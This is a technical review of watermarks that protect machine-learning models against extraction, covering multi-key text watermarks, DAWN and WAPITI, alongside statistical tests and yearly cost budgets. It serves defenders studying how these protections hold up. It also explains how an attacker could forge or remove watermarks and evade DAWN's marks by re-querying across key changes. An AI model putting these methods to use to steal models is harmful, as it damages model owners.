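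The removal attack is expensive for someone who wants training data, because it needs several requests for every token. At seven observations per token, collecting 10,000 answers of 800 tokens would take 56 million requests, compared with 10,000 for the marked answers. A distiller would probably do better to rewrite the marked answers with another model. The attack also depends on seeing several keys at about the same time. If the owner uses one key a month, an attacker needs seven months to see seven keys. The result is therefore a stronger argument against large pools of keys than against changing keys slowly.

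Pang and colleagues found no number of keys that resists both attacks well, and they recommend limiting how fast customers can send queries. The 13% they report also depends on how much text the attacker has. Aremu and colleagues tested one green-list scheme with three keys and a detector that accepts any of them, and found that 52% to 61% of attempts to forge harmful text succeeded. Their attacker had 10,000 responses of up to 800 tokens each, or at most 8 million tokens in total, and their detector allowed a false-positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1%.

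### Accepting a text only if exactly one key matches

Aremu and colleagues reduce forgery further by changing the detector. The provider marks each answer with one key from the pool, so a genuine answer should match one key. An attacker who learns from answers marked with different keys tends to produce text that matches several. The detector accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches, and treats two or more matches as a sign of tampering.

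They prove a limit on forgery that doesn't depend on how many samples the attacker collects. Let the pool contain $r$ keys, and suppose that a forged text matches each key with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of exactly one match is

$$P = r\,p\,(1-p)^{r-1}$$

There are $r$ ways to choose the matching key, which contributes $p$, and each of the other $r-1$ keys contributes $1-p$. To find the attacker's best $p$, take the derivative:

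$$\frac{dP}{dp} = r\,(1-p)^{r-2}\,(1 - rp)$$

This is zero at $p = 1/r$, where a forged text matches one key on average. Substituting that value gives the bound:

$$P \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)^{r-1}$$

The bound is 50% for two keys and 42% for four, and it never falls below about 37% however many keys the owner adds. Collecting more samples raises an attacker's chance $p$ of matching each key, but once $p$ exceeds $1/r$, where $r$ is the number of keys, raising it further makes the forgery less likely to pass.

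The proof applies only if the attacker can't sort the samples by key and the equal probabilities and independence assumed above hold. Aremu and colleagues say that hiding the keys' identities doesn't guarantee either condition. Three of their success rates for two keys (51%, 53% and 56%) are above the 50% bound, which suggests that the conditions don't always hold. Each rate is an average of five runs on 100 prompts, so chance could explain part of the excess.

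With four keys, the measured success rates were well below the bound. The abstract reports a drop from as high as 87% to as low as 1%, but these figures come from different tests. In one case, the success rate of an attacker who estimated the favoured tokens fell from 87% to 15%. In another, the success rate of an attacker who fine-tuned a model on watermarked text fell from 74% to 1%.

Attackers who could sort the samples by key did much better. When Aremu and colleagues gave the attacker labelled examples of each key's output, a classifier identified the correct key in 92% of cases, and forgery succeeded 65% of the time. Without labels, attackers who sorted texts by word frequency succeeded up to 45% of the time against a scheme with changing lists and up to 62% against one with a fixed list.

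These results all concern forgery, and neither the bound nor the detection rule protects against extraction. The pool of keys made almost no difference to removal. A paraphraser that used stolen information about the watermark hid it in 90% and 94% of texts with one key, and in 88% and 93% with four.

The detection rule would even hinder an owner looking for copies, because it rejects text that matches more than one key as a forgery. In the fine-tuning test with four keys, 54% of the attacker's outputs on one set of prompts were harmful and matched at least one key. Only 6% were harmful and matched exactly one, so the rule would reject the other 48%. Yet text that matches several of the owner's keys strongly suggests that the model was trained on the owner's answers. The owner should therefore count a match with any key, and correct for the number of keys tested.

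### What a student inherits from several keys

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) generated 640,000 texts with Llama 2 7B, half watermarked with one key and half with another. They shuffled the texts, fine-tuned another copy of the same model (the student) on them, and measured the median p-value over 200-token samples of the student's text.

A student trained on text watermarked with two keys learned both, but each less strongly than when all the text carried the same key. With Gumbel-max sampling and a two-token context, the p-value was $3 \times 10^{-17}$ with one key. With two keys, it was $3 \times 10^{-3}$ for one and $4 \times 10^{-3}$ for the other. For a green list with a one-token context, the p-value rose from $8 \times 10^{-7}$ with one key to $1 \times 10^{-2}$ and $3 \times 10^{-2}$ with two.

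These changes look less drastic in standard deviations. The Gumbel-max signal fell from about 8.4 to 2.7, and the green-list signal from 4.8 to about 2.1. Since the signal grows with the square root of the number of tokens, an owner could recover the original strength with roughly ten times as much text for Gumbel-max and five times as much for the green list. That is 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, which any suspect service would produce in a few answers. The initial Gumbel-max figure of 8.4 may also be too high, because about a third of the three-token sequences in the single-key student's text were repeats and the test counted each repeat as new evidence.

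A simple model shows what to expect from more keys. Suppose the student's training text is divided evenly among $m$ keys, and its bias towards each key is proportional to that key's share. Let $b$ be the signal per token, in standard deviations, when there is only one key. For $T$ tokens of the student's text, the expected signals are

$$z_{\text{one key}} \approx \frac{b\sqrt{T}}{m}, \qquad z_{\text{all keys added}} \approx \frac{b\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{m}}$$

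If an extraction is spread evenly over $m$ keys, an owner who tests them one at a time needs $m^2$ times as much text to get the same signal as with a single key. Adding the scores for all $m$ keys recovers the full bias but also adds the noise of $m$ tests, so the owner needs $m$ times as much text. With twelve monthly keys, separate tests need 144 times as much text and the combined test needs twelve times as much. This model predicts that two keys halve the signal, which roughly matches the green-list result of Gu and colleagues, but the Gumbel-max signal fell further, to about a third.

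For a closed model, dilution could be a bigger problem. With twelve keys used equally, each marks only about 8% of the student's training texts, and the whole-text test by Chang and colleagues failed even when 10% were marked. Nobody has shown whether a multi-key version of that test would work.

A pool of keys causes less dilution if all the keys come from the same secret sequence. In some schemes, the owner keeps a long sequence of random numbers and starts each answer at a random position in it. The detector searches for the best alignment with the whole sequence, so it can find evidence from any starting position. Gu and colleagues trained student models on text with 1, 2, 4 and 256 possible starting positions. Even with 256, the median p-value was one in 10,000, the lowest their test could give, though the underlying score was weaker.

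But an attacker can notice this kind of pool. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, point out that each starting position always gives the same answer to the same prompt. With $k$ positions, the expected number of different answers to $n$ identical queries is

$$R(n) = k\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{n}\right)$$

For 256 positions and 1,000 queries, this is about 251, whereas an ordinary model asked for a long story would give 1,000 different answers.

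In these experiments, using several keys makes a token watermark harder to learn but also weakens it in a student model. Each experiment tests a single round of attack, and none compares a fixed key with a changing one over several key periods, so it remains unclear which effect matters more over a year of repeated extraction.

### The cost of testing old keys

Each additional key gives an innocent model another chance to match. If an owner tests a suspect against $r$ keys, and each test has a false-positive rate of $\alpha$, the probability of no false match is $(1-\alpha)^r$, assuming the tests are independent. To keep the total false-positive rate at 1%, the owner solves $1-(1-\alpha)^r = 0.01$, which gives the Šidák correction:

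$$\alpha = 1 - 0.99^{1/r}$$

Suppose the owner has used a new key every week for a year. With 52 keys, $\alpha$ is about 0.019%, so the score for each key has to reach 3.55 standard deviations instead of 2.33. By the same square-root rule, the owner needs $(3.55/2.33)^2 \approx 2.3$ times as much text as with only one key to have a 50% chance of detecting a student that learned one of the keys. If 10,000 tokens were enough with one key, the owner now needs about 23,000.

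| Keys tested | False-positive rate allowed per key | Threshold in standard deviations | Text needed, relative to one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 2.81 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.084% | 3.14 | 1.8 |
| 52 | 0.019% | 3.55 | 2.3 |
| 365 | 0.0028% | 4.03 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001% | 5.61 | 5.8 |

The correction for testing many keys weakens detection only slightly, even with a million keys. Dilution weakens it much more, but the table leaves out dilution, since it was calculated for a student that learned one key at full strength. Computing time isn't much of an obstacle, since Aremu and colleagues report that checking a text takes microseconds per key.

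It is harder to verify that the stricter threshold works as intended. Aremu and colleagues set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate and tested it on 300 unmarked texts. One scheme flagged six of them (2.0%), which could be chance. To check a rate of 0.019%, an owner would need around 52,000 unmarked texts to expect ten false matches.

With 999 decoys, the ranking test of Chang and colleagues can't give a p-value below 0.001. For a total false-positive rate of 1%, the Šidák correction requires a lower value once there are more than ten real keys, so the test would not flag even a student that matches a real key better than every decoy. Testing 52 keys at the same total rate would take at least 5,174 decoys, and the owner's model would have to generate a set of answers for each one.

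The owner can avoid much of this burden by keeping good records. If account logs show that a suspicious customer collected answers in March and April, the owner can test only the keys used in those months, as long as the owner chooses those keys before seeing any results.

### Changing DAWN's key

With DAWN, changing the key can reveal the watermark. This example is based on DAWN's design, not an experiment. An attacker sends 100,000 images in January, when the key is $K_1$ and DAWN falsifies 0.5% of answers, or about 500. In February the owner switches to $K_2$, and the attacker sends the same images again. DAWN now falsifies a new set of about 500 answers, and only two or three images are likely to be in both sets.

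If the model itself hasn't changed, about 1,000 answers differ between the two months. The attacker discards those images and trains the surrogate on the remaining 99,000. This removes nearly all of the January marks and 1% of the data. The attacker doesn't need to know either key, but has to make twice as many queries.

The owner can prevent this by giving the old answer whenever an old query comes back. This requires a record of every earlier query, including those that DAWN answered correctly, because the new key might select one of them for a false answer. The record also has to cover all customers, since the attacker could repeat the images from another account. The owner only needs to store a 32-byte hash of each query and a one-byte number for its key period to look up the old key and compute the answer again. For a billion queries, that takes about 33 gigabytes. Slightly altered images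 don't match the stored hashes, so the attacks with near-duplicates still work.

The owner also gains less from changing DAWN's key than from changing the key of a text watermark, because an attacker can't learn the key of DAWN's hash from the answers, however many they collect. The main benefit is protection against leaks. Someone who has the key can work out which of their own queries DAWN answered falsely and leave them out of the copy's training data. If the owner changes the key every month, a leaked key exposes only that month's marks.

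DAWN has an advantage when an extraction lasts through several key periods. Suppose a customer sends 100,000 different images spread evenly over twelve months, with a new key each month. DAWN marks about 42 images a month, or 500 in total, the same number as with one key. Each wrong answer is a separate example in the surrogate's training data, and a later key doesn't cancel it. The owner has stored all 500 triggers with their answers and can test them together. In a text watermark, by contrast, the twelve keys favour different tokens in the same context, so their effects partly cancel out in the student.

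The owner should also test each month's triggers separately, in case the thief used only part of the data. A surrogate trained on two of the twelve months would have seen only about 83 of the 500 triggers, so it would fall well short of a 50% match on the full list but could match most of the 42 from each of those two months. If a ten-class model guesses uniformly, its chance of matching half of a month's triggers is less than one in ten billion, so under that assumption twelve separate tests add almost no risk of a false accusation.

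## Keeping the watermark through model updates, and what it costs

An owner can update a model without changing its watermark, for example by training an image classifier on this year's photographs and keeping last year's triggers, or change the key without updating the model. Most response watermarks allow the two changes to be made separately, because the key is not part of the model. With a weight watermark, the same parameters hold the triggers and everything else the model has learned, so an update can accidentally erase the watermark, and changing the key requires more training even if the model doesn't otherwise need it.

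### How fine-tuning erases triggers, and how they come back

Neural networks tend to lose an old skill when they learn a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Trigger responses are easy to lose because ordinary training data doesn't reinforce them.

*Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* measured how well five weight watermarks, including Adi-style triggers and entangled watermarks, survive fine-tuning. The researchers trained classifiers on about 70% of the CIFAR-10 training images plus 200 triggers, then fine-tuned the classifiers on the other 30%, without triggers, for 50 passes through the data. All five watermarks weakened, and none consistently outlasted the others. Triggers usually lasted longer when they all shared one secret label than when they were split among several.

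With triggers made by adding noise to photographs, the watermark success rate rose and fell during fine-tuning instead of declining steadily, even at the lowest of three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters). An owner therefore has to test the exact version customers will get, since one from slightly earlier in the same training run may score very differently.

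The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models for another 30 passes on the original training data, still without triggers, and many of the trigger responses came back. After fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, all five schemes recovered at least partly with three kinds of trigger: noisy photographs, adversarial examples and unrelated pictures of house numbers. Some models with noisy triggers returned to 100%. Responses to photographs with text stamped on them recovered least, and retraining sometimes made them worse.

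The study explains the recovery by describing the model's error as a landscape. The first training run leaves the parameters at the bottom of a basin, where the model handles both ordinary images and triggers well. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate moves them partway up the side, and training on the original data brings them back down. A higher learning rate can move them out of the basin altogether.

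An owner who trains the model in-house can include the triggers in the data for every update. Restoration is more useful when a client does the fine-tuning, because the owner can supply ordinary training images without revealing the triggers. The study also tested whether adding one batch of original data after every two batches of new data would prevent the loss. With ResNet, this helped noisy and unrelated triggers, and it helped entangled watermarks most. It didn't help with a vision transformer, and the watermark sometimes faded faster.

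When the researchers extracted copies of the marked models and retrained these surrogates on the original data with correct labels, the trigger responses did not improve, probably because a surrogate's parameters were never in the original model's basin. An owner who discovers in June that the March update erased the watermark can repair the service, but can't recover evidence against someone who extracted the model in April.

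### Copying a watermark between versions of a language model

Gu and colleagues' student models learned to favour a key's tokens by training on watermarked text. An owner can deliberately train a text watermark into a model's weights in the same way, so that the model favours the key's tokens even with an ordinary sampler.

Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, found that embedding a watermark by training on watermarked samples combines badly with updates. The embedding takes about 320,000 samples, and they cite earlier work in which as few as 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning removed the watermark. They tried to add both the watermark and fine-tuning on mathematics to Llama-2-7B, with the watermark training before, after or at the same time as the mathematics. In each case the model's score on GSM8K fell to nearly zero, and its text showed almost no sign of the watermark. The mathematics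 training set contained 7,300 problems, about 2% of the number of samples the watermark needs.

WAPITI avoids this by embedding the watermark once, in the base model, and copying the resulting change. Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ be the base model's parameters, $\theta^{\dagger}_{\text{base}}$ the same parameters after embedding, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ those of a fine-tuned version. The marked version is

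$$\theta^{\dagger}_{\text{FT}} = \theta_{\text{FT}} + \lambda\,\big(\theta^{\dagger}_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The difference in brackets is the watermark vector, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If embedding raised one parameter of the base model from 0.30 to 0.32, then with $\lambda = 1$ the owner adds 0.02 to the same parameter in every fine-tuned version. Chen and colleagues found that the watermark vector was nearly at right angles to the change that fine-tuning makes, which probably explains why adding it does little harm to the model's performance.

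With a green-list watermark, the marked mathematics model did about as well on GSM8K as the unmarked one, and the median p-value for its 200-token texts was $1.3 \times 10^{-12}$. The method failed on a chat version of Pythia-1.4B, a smaller model, where the median p-value was 0.15. An owner who serves the model only through an API would do better to apply the key during sampling. This needs no training and gave a p-value of $5.7 \times 10^{-18}$ on the same mathematics model. The vector is more useful to an owner who publishes the weights or expects somebody to steal them. These p-values come from the marked models' own text, so they don't show how well the watermark would carry over to a student model.

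Further training still weakens a watermark added in this way. After 400 steps on general web text, the mark was much harder to detect. Chen and colleagues count this as protection, because the models' specialized skills also declined, so a thief would lose those skills along with the watermark. But training a mathematics model on general web text could damage its mathematics even if it had no watermark. The result gives the owner a reason to keep an unmarked copy, apply every update to that copy and add the vector last.

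The owner can also change the key by adding a different vector to the unmarked copy. Each new key needs another 320,000 samples, but the resulting vector works for every model fine-tuned from the same base. The owner has to guard the vector as carefully as a key, since anyone who has it can subtract it to remove the watermark.

### Attaching a separate watermark module

Another way to avoid re-embedding is to leave the protected model alone and put the watermark in a second, smaller network. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Free Fine-tuning*, trained a small image network to recognise secret backgrounds and ignore everything else. The service runs both networks on each image and adds their outputs:

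$$y = y_{\text{target}} + \alpha\, y_{\text{module}}$$

The module contributes almost nothing for an ordinary photograph, so the customer gets the protected model's answer. When a photograph has a secret background, the module's prediction is confident enough to override that answer. The owner trains the module once and can attach it to any number of models, including later versions of the same model.

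Wang and colleagues watermarked ten classifiers in under 1,000 seconds, compared with over 50,000 seconds when they fine-tuned triggers into each classifier separately. On six ImageNet classifiers, the best kind of background produced the secret answer almost every time and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

They did not test the module against extraction, and its design suggests it would fail. The module does not affect the answers to ordinary photographs, so a surrogate would lose the watermark, as the copy of Jia and colleagues' two-input network did.

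A module for text avoids this problem because it influences ordinary answers. In *An End-to-End Model for Logits-Based Large Language Models Watermarking*, Wong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to adjust a language model's token scores and a second one to detect the resulting watermark. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. The two networks worked on other language models without retraining, so an owner could keep using them after changing models.

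Changing a trained watermark's key takes more computation than replacing an ordinary text watermark's key, which is only a random number. Wong and colleagues set a new key by fine-tuning for 5,000 steps, compared with 35,000 for the original training. That would take about 17 hours if all steps took equally long. The new version was also easier to defeat by paraphrasing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised 53% of paraphrased texts, down from 75% with the original version. They tested the watermark on edited text but not on student models.

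### What an update does to a response watermark

A text watermark's key keeps working when the owner replaces the model, because the sampler needs only the key, the preceding tokens and the model's current probabilities. The exception is an update that changes how the model divides text into tokens. The key determines which tokens the sampler favors, so a new vocabulary scrambles that selection much as a new key would. Chang and colleagues run the older token-counting detector by splitting the suspect's text with the teacher's tokenizer. An owner therefore has to archive each tokenizer along with the keys used with it.

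The material for testing a suspect depends more closely on the model version. For their ranking test, Chang and colleagues rebuild the bank of reference answers under the real and decoy keys whenever the teacher changes. A small weekly update might leave an old bank usable, but the owner would have to check. To build a bank later, the owner needs a working copy of the model that was in service when the suspect collected its data.

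DynaMarks also needs references from the right version, since its test compares the suspect's probabilities with those of the original model.

The simplest version of DAWN hashes the query itself, so the same queries stay marked after an update. Their false answers may change, because DAWN makes them by shuffling the model's most likely classes, and a new model may rank those classes differently. The owner must therefore store the answers that customers received, because recomputing them with the new model could give different ones.

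Updates are harder to handle for the version of DAWN that resists near-duplicate queries, because it hashes the middle layer's representation of each query, and an update changes that layer. Many queries then get new hashes even though the key is the same, so an update can expose the marks just as a key change does.

Changing DAWN's key during a model update, when customers expect some answers to change, does little to protect the watermark. Suppose an update changes the model's real answers for 3% of images, and the owner switches keys on the same day. An attacker who sends the same 100,000 images before and after sees about 3,000 changes from the update and 1,000 from the keys. Discarding all of them removes nearly all the marks and still leaves the attacker 96,000 images, compared with 99,000 if the key had changed without an update.

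The remedy for a key change was to keep giving old answers to old queries. To do the same after a model update, the owner has to run the old model or store its answers. A customer who resends a photograph then never benefits from the improved model.

### Federated learning, where the model never stops changing

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data. A central server averages their parameters, sends the new model back and repeats this, often for hundreds of rounds. Each round affects a weight watermark much like a short fine-tuning run on data without triggers. To compensate, the server can train the averaged model on the triggers before sending it out. If that takes 30 seconds a round, 500 rounds add a little over four hours.

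The server already trains on triggers every round, so it can change them without a separate training run. The old triggers then lose their effect over the following rounds. However, participants receive the model's parameters, so they don't need to extract it through an API and can run it without a response watermark. A response watermark would protect the finished model only against outside customers.

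### The cost of each part

Embedding an entangled watermark roughly doubles the computation for training, according to Chakraborty and colleagues. In the persistence study, the certified watermark took much longer per pass than the other schemes because it averages training signals over 50 noisy copies of the parameters. *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for models that control robots. The method involves fine-tuning two comparison models in addition to the protected one, which takes about three times as much computation as fine-tuning the protected model alone, and then training a detector for 2,000 steps. A response watermark such as DAWN or SynthID-Text needs no training.

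**Delay.** A weight watermark adds no delay to a query, and DAWN adds only the time to compute a hash. The watermark in Claude should also take very little computation compared with running the model, since a scheme of its type only computes some hashes and adjusts a few probabilities for each token. According to *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, drawing a random key for each query adds negligible computation too.

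Watermarks that run an extra network add more overhead. Wong and colleagues' module increased the time to generate 200 tokens by 8.3% with OPT-1.3B, the model they trained it on. With Llama-2-7B the increase was 61%, mainly because the service had to translate between two token vocabularies at every step. Wang and colleagues use ResNet-18 as their image module. Attaching it to ResNet-50, a common classifier, would raise the computation per image by almost half.

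At a marking rate of 0.5%, DAWN deliberately returns up to 500,000 wrong answers for every 100 million queries. A weight watermark can unintentionally cause more by lowering the model's accuracy. If entangled watermarks lowered a classifier's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, as in Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, customers would get 1.5 million more wrong answers over the same number of queries.

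Keys take up almost no storage. A new 32-byte key every minute for a year adds up to 17 megabytes. Old model versions take far more. A language model with 14 billion parameters occupies about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 52 weekly versions fill about 1.5 terabytes.

Simple detection can check a suspect model's text quickly. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery* reports times of microseconds per key, while Wong and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds per 200 tokens for a green-list scheme. The gap probably reflects different software. Even at the slower speed, checking 10,000 tokens against 52 keys would take only 13 minutes. But some schemes search for the best alignment between the text and a long random sequence. Wong and colleagues measured 80 seconds per 200 tokens for one of these, so the same check would take 58 hours.

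The ranking test of Chang and colleagues takes much more computation. Each key takes about 27 minutes on one graphics processor. With the 999 decoys needed for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the total is 450 GPU-hours (hours on one processor). The owner's model also has to write 512 answers of at least 512 tokens under each key, or more than 260 million tokens. The finished bank takes only 31 megabytes, and the verifier can reuse it for any number of suspects. Testing each suspect then takes about 1.6 GPU-hours, and the verifier also has to pay for its answers to 1,900 questions. The test scores only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so a verifier who can limit the answers to that length has to buy about a million tokens instead of ten million.

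The table shows what makes each cost grow.

| Cost | More model updates | More key changes | More suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a weight watermark | Grows | Grows, unless an update was due anyway | No effect |
| Extracting trial surrogates to test a weight watermark | Grows | Grows, unless an update was due anyway | No effect |
| Delay and deliberately wrong answers | No effect, grows with queries | No effect | No effect |
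| Archive of model versions | Grows | Grows for a weight watermark only | No effect |
| Record of old DAWN queries | No effect, grows with queries | Needed only if the key changes | No effect |
| Reference answers for the ranking test | Grows if each version needs its own | Grows with the number of keys tested together | No effect |
| Querying and scoring suspects | No effect | Grows for trigger sets in the weights | Grows |

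### A yearly budget for an image classifier

The following budget compares eight ways to protect one classifier for a year. It relies on these assumptions:

- Training the classifier from scratch takes 100 GPU-hours, as Lukas and colleagues found for ImageNet. The owner does this once a year.
- The weekly schedule adds 51 updates of 5 GPU-hours each.
- The weight watermark is an entangled one with 100 triggers per key. It doubles the cost of every training run.
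- When the key changes, it changes monthly, so there are 12 keys and 11 changes. If the model is otherwise fixed, each change takes a separate run of 10 GPU-hours. If the model changes weekly, the new triggers go into an update that was due anyway.
- After every training run with a weight watermark, the owner extracts a trial surrogate to confirm that the watermark carries over. This uses 500,000 images, about 40% of ImageNet, and takes 40 GPU-hours.
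- The response watermark is DAWN, hashing each image directly, with a marking rate of 0.5% and 100 million queries a year. The owner extracts one trial surrogate a year, because a surrogate learns DAWN's marks directly from the answers and not through the protected model's weights.
- A model version takes 100 megabytes and an image 100 kilobytes. If DAWN's key changes, the owner also stores 33 bytes per query.
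- The owner tests five suspects. For DAWN, this means checking each one against the trigger sets of ten suspicious accounts, each with 500 triggers.

| Watermark | Model updates | Keys | Extra training, GPU-hours | Trial surrogates, GPU-hours | Total GPU-hours | Storage, gigabytes | Queries to suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | Yearly | 1 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 0.1 | 500 |
| Weight | Yearly | 12 | 210 | 480 | 690 | 1.3 | 6,000 |
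| Weight | Weekly | 1 | 355 | 2,080 | 2,435 | 5.2 | 500 |
| Weight | Weekly | 12 | 355 | 2,080 | 2,435 | 5.3 | 6,000 |
| Response | Yearly | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 50.1 | 25,000 |
| Response | Yearly | 12 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 53.4 | 25,000 |
| Response | Weekly | 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 55.2 | 25,000 |
| Response | Weekly | 12 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 58.5 | 25,000 |

Monthly keys make the weight watermark almost five times as expensive for a classifier that changes once a year, but they add no computing cost for one that changes every week, because the owner is already training and testing each new version. This assumes that a short update is enough to embed new triggers firmly, which the owner would have to confirm with the trial surrogates.

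Those trials account for 85% of the computing in the weekly cases. An owner who ran them once a month would need 835 GPU-hours instead of 2,435, but might serve a version without a working watermark for several weeks before noticing.

DAWN's storage consists almost entirely of trigger images, because the owner has to keep each marked query. The table shows little overhead for changing DAWN's key, but it leaves out the stale answers that customers get when they resend old images.

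At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, even the most expensive case costs less than $5,000 a year. The table leaves out staff time, which could easily cost more, especially where people have to register keys, investigate failed trials and maintain old versions.

### The same budget for a language model

With a text watermark, most of the computation happens when the owner accuses somebody. Suppose an owner uses a SynthID-type watermark and the ranking test, has five suspects, and wants a total false-positive rate of 0.1% for each. According to account logs, the suspicious accounts collected answers in March and April.

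If the model and the key stayed the same all year, the owner needs one bank of 1,000 keys. That takes 450 GPU-hours, and the suspects take another 8, for a total of 458. With monthly keys, the owner has to test two real keys, so each needs a stricter threshold. This requires 1,999 decoys and raises the total to about 908 GPU-hours.

Weekly updates complicate the references, because about nine model versions were in service during those two months. Building a separate bank for each version would take at least 4,050 GPU-hours for a single key. The owner might instead build one mixed bank per key, with about 57 answers from each version, which would take about 450 GPU-hours for one key or 900 for two. This seems reasonable, since the student also learned from a mixture, but the owner would have to try it on test students before relying on it.

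Putting the watermark in the weights with WAPITI would also require making the vectors. An owner who keeps the same base model all year needs one vector if the key is fixed, or twelve if it changes monthly, however often the fine-tuned model changes. A new base model would need new vectors.

The figures for monthly keys also hold only if the logs are good enough to narrow the search. Testing all twelve keys at the same total error rate would take about 12,000 decoys and 5,400 GPU-hours, six times as much as testing two keys.
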